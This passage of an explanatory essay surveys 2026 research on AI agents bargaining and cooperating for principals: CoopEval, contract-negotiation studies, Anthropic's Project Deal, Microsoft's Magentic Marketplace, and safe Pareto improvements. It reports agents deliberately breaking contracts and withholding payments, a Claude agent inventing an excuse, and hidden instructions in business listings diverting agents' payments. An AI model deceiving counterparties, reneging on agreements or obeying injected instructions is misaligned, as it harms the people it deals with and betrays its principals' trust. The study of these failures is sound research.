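Selection by earnings had mixed effects. In a simulated population of six playing at one table, it favoured Qwen, because the player who contributes least at a table always earns the most there. At 90% risk, the resulting populations reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 playing at many tables, selection favoured Gemini whenever the risk was moderate or high, because Qwen players lowered earnings at their own tables. So the race to the bottom that Willis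 and colleagues found is not inevitable, even without binding agreements.

### Giving the agents a way to bind themselves

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways to make cooperation rewarding. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return.

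In the table, 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the projected result if users keep switching to the models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate this projection for reputation, where partners change every round.

| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; one round only | 7% | 2% |
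| Repetition | An 80% chance of another round with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Basic reputation | A new partner each round, with a record of its recent games | 32% | n/a |
| Fuller reputation | The same, plus the records of the partner's past partners | 23% | n/a |
| Mediation | A mediator with published rules, to whom players can hand over their move | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Binding payments between players that depend on what they do | 80% | 100% |

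Without any mechanism to encourage cooperation, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. They were faithfully pursuing a narrow interest, because a delegate told to maximise its own points in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma should defect. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of newer models and prompts, but it used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating can earn an agent more points over time.

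Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms can support full cooperation between self-interested players, although their result for basic reputation relies on a weaker kind of equilibrium. The players agree to cooperate, but to defect if anyone cheats, which makes cheating unprofitable. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. Everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. A careful delegate might defect because it distrusts the others.

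The reputation results are the study's best evidence that the models lacked skill, because distrust does not easily explain them. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, although a reputation system is meant to reward good conduct. More information about partners made the results worse, and so did a higher chance of another round, which should have made a good reputation more valuable.

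The results with mediation and contracts were more encouraging. Each model proposed a mediator or a contract, the group voted on the proposals, and one good proposal was often enough for everyone. Under mediation, the two Gemini versions, Claude and GPT-5.2 averaged between 76% and 87%, compared with 58% for Qwen3-30B and 24% for GPT-4o. The latter two often failed to use a mediator that would have helped them. The more capable models were better at cooperating once they had a suitable tool. A supporter of the sufficiency claim would expect this, though the researchers supplied the tools and enforced the results.

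The effect of users' choices also depends on whether agents can make binding promises. Users who copy the best earners abandon cooperative delegates when promises don't bind, as in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated, but the same copying drives out defectors when promises do bind. Contracts did not benefit every principal equally, though. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114%, more than its share of full cooperation, while Claude averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts, which means it sometimes misread a principal who had asked for as many points as possible.

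### Bargaining from unequal positions

In most of these games, the players are in similar positions. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) made one side stronger in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two players cross a board of 16 squares, most of them red or blue, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they may need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points and every leftover chip earns 5. Each player tries to maximise its own score and gets no reward for beating the other.

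On half of the 80 boards, the red player can reach the goal alone but the blue player can't. If red takes the shortest route alone, it scores 70 and blue scores 0. If the routes allow it, blue could pay for two of red's moves in return for red paying for one of blue's. Red would then score 75 and blue 65. But when the players could make only non-binding promises to pay for each other's moves, none of the six models left both players better off than they would have been alone on any of these boards. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions of Llama 4 and two of Qwen 3, each playing against a copy of itself. The rate at which they broke their promises ranged from 1% for Claude to 94% for the smaller Qwen model.

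Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before they moved. In one version, a program listed the squares that each player would pay for and collected the chips automatically. This raised the players' combined score across all boards from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the unequal boards, the weaker player's score rose by 68%, but the stronger player's score did not rise significantly. In 49% of these contracts, both players paid for the same number of squares even though only one of them needed help.

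The stronger delegate seems to have missed more profitable deals through a lack of skill, which is also the explanation Wyse and colleagues suggest. Another possible explanation is that it misread its principal by preferring a fair deal to a profitable one, and Claude did appeal to fairness in 74% of its negotiations. But when the contracts transferred points instead of chips, the deals were much less equal. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player received any points from the other. The models seem to have used a strong position when the gain was easy to see, but missed the gain when they also had to plan a new route.

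Contracts in ordinary language made some results worse. On boards where both players needed help, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with an automatic contract, and 46% when a judge had to interpret what the players had agreed in conversation. The contracts typically covered too few squares, so the players still had to trade, but under the ordinary-language contracts they traded less, often because they thought the contract was enough. Both principals lost as a result, so this failure also came from a lack of skill.

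These models were older or smaller than the best available when the study appeared in July 2026, and all except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each kind of contract.

### Do newer models bargain better?

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested the more recent models Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. In the main setting, one agent played a customer who needed regular food deliveries, and the other played a caterer who faced changing prices, spoilage and lost ingredients. They negotiated a contract in ordinary language. In a separate test, the models carried out ready-made contracts over 11 simulated weeks.

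The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. In settings without randomness, their contracts were close to efficient. In one of the most unpredictable settings, only 3 of the 9 pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them found better deals without seeing the other side's private information. The models rarely added clauses for what should happen if something went wrong, and 15% of their contracts across all settings left at least one side worse off than no deal. The models were capable and had clear goals and high reasoning effort, so this is among the strongest evidence for the orthogonality objection.

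After signing, however, agents told only to maximise their own utility often broke contracts with partners who had kept their word. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of its games as a customer, usually by withholding the final payment after all the food had arrived. From the agents' written reasoning, Sajja and colleagues estimate that 94% of customers' breaches were deliberate. The agents were faithfully pursuing the narrow interest they had been given. Telling them not to cheat, or that they would deal with the same partner again, greatly reduced the breaches but also lowered the agents' earnings.

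Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, warn against inferring motives from behaviour like this alone. An agent that gives something up for another may value the other's success, or it may expect a favour in return. They recommend changing one incentive at a time, for example by hiding the agent's choice from its partner, and checking whether the agent still helps. In their tests, several leading models had to do tasks to pay for their running costs. Different models cooperated for different reasons. A new description of the task or of the agent's role could also change a model's behaviour dramatically, so a failure under one prompt may disappear under another.

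Some failures are hard to blame on the prompt. *Mind or Message?* (2026) describes 160 negotiations over several issues, including one on which both sides wanted exactly the same thing. The agents reached a deal 96% of the time, but 77% of the deals did not include the outcome both sides wanted most on that issue. Fewer than 1% of the deals were efficient. No principal would have wanted these results, so the problem was the agents' lack of skill.

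*When LLM Agents Negotiate* provides the best evidence that bargaining skill rises with capability. It compares nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a buyer with private information about demand. The companies' most capable models captured 98.9% of the available gains, compared with 91.0% for their weakest. The weakest models accepted a deal that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the most capable never did. But the models took about three rounds to agree, when theory predicts little more than one. If delay reduces a deal's value, the slow agreement wasted between 21% and 34% of the gains.

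The prompts in that study gave the agents the payoff formulas and the relevant probabilities. The agents that Sajja and colleagues tested had to work out for themselves what a contract would be worth once prices moved and food spoiled, and they did much worse. Cooperative skill seems to lag more when agents have to foresee what could go wrong with their own agreement than when someone has already set out the problem.

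## Claude agents trading for Anthropic's staff

Most experiments with language-model agents use imaginary principals and goods, but in December 2025 Anthropic let copies of Claude trade its employees' real belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the experiment. Claude agents bargained for both buyers and sellers, and the employees then met to hand over the items sold.

### A week of haggling on Slack

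Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered, and each got a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each employee's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents met in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where a program picked them at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once trading began, the employees could not step in and the agents could not consult them.

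The agents listed over 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They negotiated in ordinary language with no set procedure. One asked $75 for a broken folding bike, another offered $55, and they settled on $65. Employees later rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings averaged about 4. Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service. The short interviews left gaps in what the agents knew, and one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

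These figures show that the agents could find deals their principals accepted, but not how many good trades the agents missed. Most of the listed items seem to have gone unsold, either because nobody wanted them or because the agents failed to find interested buyers or agree on terms with them.

### A stronger agent against a weaker one

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. Employees actually exchanged goods based on only one run, which was one of the two all-Opus runs. They learned which run was real and how the runs differed only after filling in a survey about all four.

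Opus did better than Haiku as both seller and buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. The bike that Opus sold for $65 went for $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. In the mixed runs, employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. Anthropic cautions that its estimates of the price differences may be too high if Opus was also better at choosing whom to deal with.

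The employees barely noticed the difference between the models. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the bundles of goods that their agents had bought and sold, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku bundle, a split that chance could easily produce. They gave the two models' deals nearly identical ratings for fairness. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. But someone who sees only a finished deal has little to compare it with, since nobody in a real market would see the same bike sell four times.

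A higher price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense, so most of Opus's advantage was a transfer between colleagues. The four runs produced 782 deals, and the three hypothetical runs averaged 199, slightly more than the real one. Two of those three included Haiku, so there is no obvious sign that weaker agents reduced the amount of trade. The sufficiency claim is about whether delegates find gains, so it is consistent with a skilled delegate capturing more of them. Even so, each employee would have had a reason to pay for a better model, and if everyone had done so, the price advantages would have cancelled out.

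Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in the interview. Anthropic notes some tension with the finding by Imas and colleagues that results depend heavily on who writes the instructions. The two experiments may be measuring different things, because Claude got its instructions by interviewing each employee, which would have helped people who are bad at writing them.

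### Why cooperation came easily

Almost every condition of the sufficiency claim held before the agents made their first offer. The employees wanted to get rid of some things and get others, so trade could benefit both sides. Anthropic had promised to carry out the agreed exchanges and settled the money through gift cards, so no agent had to worry that the other side would keep the goods. Buyers and sellers were colleagues who would see each other again, and one told Claude that he wanted to come across as nice and "not a haggler".

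Unlike the laboratories' delegates in Lyon and Turin, the agents could also revise their offers. An agent asking $75 for a bike could lower its price after an offer of $55, and if the talks failed, it could try 67 other agents. All the agents were versions of Claude, which probably helped them converge on customs such as splitting the difference.

Models from competing companies can also reach agreement easily, as they did in Sajja and colleagues' food-delivery negotiations, but many of those agents later broke their contracts. The agents in Project Deal had no opportunity to break their agreements.

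A real business can also refuse to deal with a customer's agent. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced that it would no longer accept bookings from customers' AI agents. According to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents*, the airline cited the danger of sharing passwords, the risk of unintended purchases, and safety declarations that a passenger must make in person. JetBlue's president suggested, and United's chief executive confirmed, that another motive was airlines' fear that the companies behind the agents will eventually want a share of each sale. The traveller and the airline might both gain from an easier booking, but the agent's developer has its own interest in how they divide that gain.

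### Accepting the first offer

In a simulated market, researchers can calculate what the agents missed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The fictional businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. A customer might want crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to find a business that offered everything, ask about whatever its listing left out, and pay as little as possible.

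An order that met every requirement was worth twice its average price to the customer, and one that missed any requirement was worth nothing. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a suitable meal was worth $40, so a customer who paid $20 gained $20. A customer who required live music and paid $20 for the right food in a restaurant without it lost $20.

When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best suited its customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customers' total gains very close to the maximum. When agents had to write their own search queries, total gains fell, though the leading models still beat a shopper who knew the prices but not the amenities. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses,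 however many they saw.

The agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the version of the market, and hardly ever accepted the third. This does no harm if the offers are equally good, but it gives restaurants more reason to answer quickly than to cook well or charge less.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to agents' mistakes, since the agents had no incentive to work against their customers. The study therefore partly supports the orthogonality objection, although the skill the agents lacked is closer to comparison shopping than to bargaining. The study may exaggerate the waste because it counts only customers' gains. When a customer overpays for a suitable meal, the restaurant receives the extra money, whereas an unsuitable meal is a real loss.

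Capability helped with some weaknesses more than others. Some businesses put fake awards in their descriptions, or hidden instructions telling agents to choose them. Hidden instructions often diverted all the payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models, but the tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some tests, though, Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time. All these models are more than a year old, and a developer who knew about this behavior could probably train a model not to do it.

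### Trades that no scheme can secure

Even if future agents are loyal and perfectly skilled, two of them can still fail to close a deal that would benefit both principals, because each knows something the other doesn't. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983.

Suppose a used bike has one possible buyer. The owner and the buyer each value it at some amount between $0 and $100. Every amount is equally likely, the two values are independent, and each party knows only its own. A sale is worthwhile whenever the buyer values the bike more than the owner does. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no scheme can guarantee every worthwhile sale if both sides are free to walk away and nobody outside adds money.

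As in the sale of the printing press, each side gains by misstating its value. One scheme removes this incentive. If the buyer's stated value is higher than the owner's, the buyer pays the owner's stated value and the owner receives the buyer's. Neither can improve its own price by lying, because its statement affects only whether the sale happens. But if the bike is worth $60 to the buyer and $40 to the owner, the buyer pays $40, the owner receives $60, and somebody else has to supply the missing $20, which equals the entire gain from the sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof implies that no other scheme that secures every worthwhile sale needs a smaller subsidy on average.

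To see how much is lost without a subsidy, let the values run from 0 to 1, with 1 standing for $100. If *d* is the buyer's value minus the owner's, small gaps are more common than large ones, and the density of a gap of size *d* is 1 − *d*. The average gain from making every worthwhile sale is

∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6.

The best scheme without a subsidy completes a sale only when the gap is at least 1/4. Its average gain is

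∫ from 1/4 to 1 of *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 9/64,

which is about 84% of 1/6.

A simple procedure can achieve this. Each side submits a sealed offer, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the owner's, they trade at the price halfway between. In 1983, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this procedure, in which neither side could do better on average by offering something else. Each side takes two thirds of what the bike is worth to it, then the buyer adds $8.33 and the owner adds $25. A buyer who values the bike at $60 therefore offers $48.33, and an owner who values it at $40 asks for $51.67. There is no sale, although one would have gained them $20 in total.

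| Scheme | Worthwhile sales completed | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $50 | 50% | $12.50 | 75% |
| Sealed offers | 56% | $14.06 | 84% |
| Every worthwhile sale | 100% | $16.67 | 100% |

Making the delegates more loyal or more skilled doesn't help, because they already shade their offers on their principals' behalf and the theorem covers every possible way of bargaining. Taken literally, the sufficiency claim is therefore false for such bargains. Its defenders can fairly reply that human negotiators face the same limit, and that agents can get closer to it because their time costs less and they are more patient.

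The limit applies only when the parties can't be sure that a trade would benefit them both. If everyone knew that the bike was worth less than $50 to its owner and more than $50 to the buyer, they could always trade at a fixed price of $50. The 84% figure is specific to evenly spread values. The loss also shrinks quickly as more people buy and sell similar goods, because each person has less influence on the price.

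### Proving what something is worth

The theorem assumes that neither side can prove how much it values the item. If both could, a program could read the two values, set the price halfway between them and complete every worthwhile sale. Both sides would have to disclose their values at the same time, since neither would want to go first.

Agents make such a program easy to build. Anthropic could have written one that read each employee's interview and matched buyers with sellers. But it would have verified only what the employees had told Claude. If the buyer knew that the program would use her figure to set the price, she would do best to tell her own agent that the bike was worth $48.33 to her. The owner would say $51.67, and the sale would fail as before. The true values, which had been private to the agents, would now be private to the principals.

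Disclosure helps more when the evidence comes from somewhere else. A caterer can show what it paid for ingredients, and a seller can show a rival's written offer. Businesses keep more of these records than people selling an old bike, so their delegates could probably prove more. A private buyer's best evidence might be years of purchases and messages, which she may not want any program to read just to save a few dollars.

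Forbidding the agents to lie would not remove the limit, because an agent can offer $48.33 and decline to say how much its principal values the item without saying anything false. Securing every sale would require a rule that the agents also disclose what they know.

### What a model owes the other side

Developers ask their models to tell the truth to people they don't represent. Anthropic's constitution, from January 2026, distinguishes the principals on whose behalf Claude acts from other people whose interests it should only take into account. Under the constitution, if Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent representing someone else, possibly another copy of Claude, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party "without representing their interests". Claude should be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, but it doesn't have to follow their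 instructions, and it may treat them with suspicion if they act in bad faith.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, on 29 October 2026. One of its five central values is care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says this includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example close to a negotiation. A traveller asks ChatGPT to get a $150 change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline's staff say they make exceptions only for the bereaved. ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the traveller is willing to pay.

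The Spec also tells the model not to reveal what a user has told it in confidence when it messages other people. An agent that follows both rules will neither lie about its principal's limit nor disclose it, and the sealed offers failed under those conditions.

A rule is more useful to the other side if the principal cannot switch it off. Anthropic ranks ethics, including honesty, above helpfulness, so Claude should not lie for a user who would profit from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that users can explicitly override some of OpenAI's rules, but only OpenAI can change those at the highest level, which include a ban on breaking the law. ChatGPT should therefore refuse to tell a lie that amounts to fraud, whatever the user says. The new Spec also forbids the model to get around a prohibition by delegating to somebody else, so ChatGPT should not hire a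 less scrupulous agent to call the airline.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow these documents. In Project Deal, which took place before Anthropic published the constitution, one agent explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new flat. The lie was harmless, and Anthropic suspects Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. But a buyer who noticed the lie would have had some reason to doubt what the same agent said about a bike.

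### Would principals accept the cost?

These rules add a little social alignment to a delegate that is otherwise directly aligned with its principal, at the principal's expense. The traveller, for example, loses $150. But an agent is sometimes worth more to its principal if the other side can believe it, because its statements then make a commitment or a description credible (condition 4).

Suppose half of all used bikes are sound and half have a hidden fault. A sound bike is worth $100 to a buyer and $80 to its owner, and a faulty one is worth $40 to a buyer and $20 to its owner. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $70, the average, so owners of sound bikes don't sell. Buyers realise this, and pay at most $40 for the faulty bikes that remain. If buyers know that a particular AI model never misdescribes what it sells, owners of sound bikes can sell through it for between $80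 and $100. Owners of faulty bikes lose nothing, because buyers already assumed that any bike for sale was faulty.

If owners of sound bikes would accept $60 instead, all the bikes could sell for up to $70 without the rule. An honest agent would then cost the owner of a faulty bike at least part of the difference between $70 and $40, so that owner would rather use a different model. Principals with something to hide are therefore likely to resent the rule, while those with something good to prove are likely to accept it.

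Whether the rule survives this depends on whether buyers can tell which model a seller is using. If a buyer can see which model is selling the bike, choosing one that is free to lie will look suspicious. If she can't, she has no reason to believe an honest agent more than a dishonest one, so the honest agent's principal gives up the gains from lying without being trusted more. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not necessarily its specialised ones, and a seller could use another developer's model. If buyers can't tell these models apart, users who copy the best earners may abandon honest agents, as they did cooperative ones in Willis and colleagues' large groups.

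Principals may also accept losing some deals to honesty because they already do so with human employees. A firm can be sued if its salesman lies about a product, so an agent that won't lie may lose the firm some sales but also protects it from liability. The traveller can still call the airline and invent a death herself. She just can't tell a machine to succeed "by any means" and have it lie for her. Köbis and colleagues linked that kind of vague instruction to cheating.

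Consideration for the other side is harder to justify to a principal than honesty, because it doesn't make her offers easier to believe and she can't easily see how much it costs her. Claude was sometimes too generous in Tewolde and colleagues' games. In Project Deal, Opus charged buyers more when Haiku represented them, and a rule of honesty would not have stopped it. An Opus agent that accepted lower prices from weaker agents would have cost its principal money, and few people would knowingly choose such an agent unless the buyer was a colleague.

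## Leaving the research on bargaining to AI

The sufficiency claim also suggests that people can concentrate on alignment now and leave research on bargaining to AI later, if capable and aligned systems will be able to work out how to cooperate. Kosoy and Shulman both expected AI to do much of this research. The advice is good only if nobody does anything in the meantime that the systems cannot undo.

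Research on *safe Pareto improvements* is a useful test case because the person who leads it expects advanced AI to adopt them without help, but still thinks people should work on them now. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. It reduces what the parties lose if they fail to agree, but doesn't settle who gets what. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives two main examples: redirecting threats towards something harmless, and replacing a destructive conflict with a milder one.

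### Threatening something worthless

Suppose an AI delegate looks after a museum's digital archive, which is worth 100 to the museum. A criminal's delegate threatens to delete the archive unless the museum pays 30. The museum's delegate gives in to such threats only 70% of the time, because always paying would attract more of them. When it refuses, the criminal's delegate deletes the archive, which leaves the criminal 2 worse off because it increases the risk of arrest. On average, the museum loses 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 100 = 51, and the criminal gains 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 2 = 20.4.

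Before any threat arrives, the museum could openly change its delegate so that it also cares about a useless file of random digits. The delegate would then be as likely to pay 30 to save this file as to save the archive. If deleting the file costs the criminal only 1, the criminal does better by threatening the file than by threatening the archive.

| | Criminal threatens the archive | Criminal threatens the file |
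|---|---|---|
| **Museum's average loss** | 51 | 21 |
| **Criminal's average gain** | 20.4 | 20.7 |

The museum pays as often as before, but when it refuses, it loses only some random digits. The delegate's concern for the file is a *surrogate goal*. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

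The delegate must not resist threats against the file more than threats against the archive just because nothing real is at stake. If it gave in to threats against the file only half the time, the criminal would average 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 1 = 14.5 and would go back to threatening the archive. This is why DiGiovanni describes a delegate that really cares about the new goal, slightly more than about the old one. A delegate that only pretended to care would be tempted to refuse the criminal's demand.

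The museum would also have to avoid inviting new threats. Someone who could delete the file of digits but could never reach the archive could now extort money, so the delegate should give in only to people who could have carried out the original threat against the archive.

The museum gains by giving its delegate an aim the museum does not share, as the owner does by rewarding his manager for output. The owner gains at his rival's expense, but the museum's choice also benefits the criminal. In both cases, the new aim helps only if the other side can see it.

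### A fallback for when demands clash

Oesterheld later generalised the idea with Vincent Conitzer. As DiGiovanni and colleagues explain, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) considered principals who cannot even assign probabilities to how their delegates will play a game. The principals tell the delegates to play a modified game instead, with some moves removed and different payoffs. They choose the modification so that every principal does at least as well as in the original game, however the delegates would have played it.

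DiGiovanni and colleagues built a version, which they call renegotiation, for delegates that do assign probabilities and can read each other's programs. Their example is again the two assistants scheduling a meeting. Each principal's favourite slot is worth 3 to that principal and 1 to the other, the third slot is worth 1 to each, and a clash is worth nothing. A stubborn program always insists on its principal's favourite, and a flexible one gives way only to a stubborn one.

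A *renegotiation program* starts from one of these plans and adds a clause. The program checks whether the other program has a similar clause, and if not, it follows its original plan. If both have one, it works out what the two original plans would lead to. If the plans would clash and both clauses propose the same better outcome, such as the third slot, the programs choose that outcome.

| First program, second program | Payoffs without the clause | Payoffs if both have the clause |
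|---|---|---|
| Stubborn, stubborn | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stubborn, flexible | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Flexible, stubborn | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Flexible, flexible | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The change is safe because nobody does worse in any row. The assistants don't have to agree on who deserves the better slot, and each makes the same demand as before.

The fallback can itself be unpleasant. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor they will build. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation clauses, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they then struggle for control without setting off the device.

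Or they could simulate the conflict. The two countries that each expected 40 from a war could instead accept the result of a lottery with the same odds, worth 50 to each. DiGiovanni cites single combat, in which one champion fights for each army, as a historical precedent, but notes important differences.

### When each side would join

The clause helps only if both assistants add it, so each needs a reason to do so. Suppose the first assistant has chosen the stubborn program and is deciding whether to add the clause. If the other program has no matching clause, adding one makes no difference. If the other program has one, a clash yields 1 instead of 0. So the first assistant should add the clause, as long as doing so does not make the other assistant bargain harder.

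DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that nobody punishes a program merely for being willing to renegotiate, and that an assistant will choose the clause if it expects to do equally well with or without it. Under these assumptions, each side prefers some renegotiation program to its original one.

The sides may still propose different fallbacks. If the first assistant wants clashes to lead to the first slot and the second wants them to lead to the second slot, their clauses won't match. The paper's partial solution is for each program to accept a set of fallbacks. Each side is always willing to include the outcome that gives everyone the least they could get in any efficient outcome. In this example, that is the third slot, worth 1 to each. A stubborn rival gets no more from it than from giving way, so accepting it doesn't reward stubbornness.

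In the dispute between the laboratories in Lyon and Turin, where each delegate can demand 60 hours or 40, this rule guarantees each laboratory 40. If both delegates demand 60, 20 hours would be wasted instead of 100. The paper proves that the rule can't guarantee more, because a delegate confident of getting 60 may reject anything less, even over several rounds of renegotiation.

The guarantee can also be worth nothing. If the delegates could demand any number of hours, giving all 100 to either side would be efficient. The least each could get in an efficient outcome would then be 0, which is also what each gets from a clash. The guarantee would not prevent the war between the two countries either, since each expects 40 from fighting and would get 0 by surrendering. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton state in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that the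 result rules out only the worst conflicts, in which both sides would have been better off accepting any demand. Nuclear annihilation is a likely example. The result also requires each side to commit independently of the other and to be certain that the other's commitments are genuine.

A fallback can lead people to demand more. Suppose the second assistant thinks there is only a 10% chance that the first will submit a flexible program. Without a fallback, stubbornness yields an average of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and flexibility yields 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it chooses flexibility. If it expects a clash to lead to the third slot, stubbornness yields 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 and flexibility yields 1, so it chooses stubbornness. If the first assistant is also stubborn, the fallback reduces its principal's payoff from 3 to 1.

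The first assistant still has no reason to leave out the clause, because it would then get 0. But its principal would have been better off if nobody had thought of fallbacks. And if the first program turns out to have no clause, the second assistant's new stubbornness causes a clash.

DiGiovanni gives two conditions meant to prevent this. *Participation independence* requires a side to make the same demands as it would if the other had not taken part. The second assistant meets this condition because it chose its program without seeing the first assistant's. *Foreknowledge independence* requires a side to make the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other would not take part. The second assistant fails this condition because it would have been flexible had it known this. Some researchers think the stricter condition is necessary, but DiGiovanni says the exact argument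 for it is still unclear.

Other problems remain unresolved. A system might judge its opponents by a crude test, such as whether they use safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against those that do. One of the 2024 paper's programs offers its fallback unconditionally, so a rival risks little by demanding more. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would fix this but has not yet confirmed it. Oesterheld has also pointed out that a party may prefer a third option to both its default strategy and the improved version of it. For instance, the museum could adopt a surrogate goal and a tougher policy on threats at the same time.

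### What early choices could rule out

Readers of such work often ask why advanced AI would not figure this out for itself. DiGiovanni largely agrees that it would. He thinks that if safe Pareto improvements make everyone better off, systems capable of causing a catastrophe will probably use them. He does not consider this overwhelmingly likely, because people or earlier AI systems might remove the option first, which he calls *lock-out*.

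The simplest kind comes from a hasty commitment. Suppose Lyon's laboratory signs an irrevocable contract requiring its delegate to leave the computer idle whenever the two demands clash. If Turin later proposes that each side take 40 hours after a clash, Lyon's delegate can recognize that this would be better, but the contract prevents it from accepting.

A sensible safety rule could have a similar effect. A developer worried about misalignment might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval, and that rule would also cover adopting a surrogate goal. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt one. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans. The example is rather remote, since the catastrophe most people want to prevent would already have happened, and a clever misaligned system might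 abuse the exception. Having a committee approve surrogate goals in advance would be a safer way to keep the option open.

Lock-out can also result from making commitments in the wrong order. If the museum adopts its surrogate goal first, a delegate that cares about the file decides how to respond to threats, so the delegate has a reason to avoid provoking them. If the museum commits to a tough policy first and adopts the surrogate goal afterwards, the criminal may suspect that the museum chose the policy because it knew the threats would be harmless. DiGiovanni says that surrogate goals arguably work only if a system adopts them before making any other commitments about bargaining. If so, the advice to wait is bad for surrogate goals, unless the system also delays every other bargaining commitment.

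None of this establishes how likely lock-out is. The agenda describes scenarios without giving probabilities, and one of its aims is to collect more scenarios and turn them into a checklist for developers. It also says that a checklist might be the wrong remedy if most of the risk comes from commitment races, or if telling people and AI systems about safe Pareto improvements would be enough.

### Proofs and judgment

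DiGiovanni also plans to hand over some of the research to AI, so the disagreement is partly about which questions AI can already answer. In his experience, which he calls anecdotal, current models help with some tasks but are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material.

His team has begun to test models more systematically. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes how to look for clear mistakes, such as recommending an irreversible commitment without considering safer options. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a first report on whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, and a benchmark in progress, but it gives no failure rates. According to the agenda, clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes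 prompts. Progress has been slow for lack of people. One of the eight research fellows who joined the Center that summer was working on the subject.

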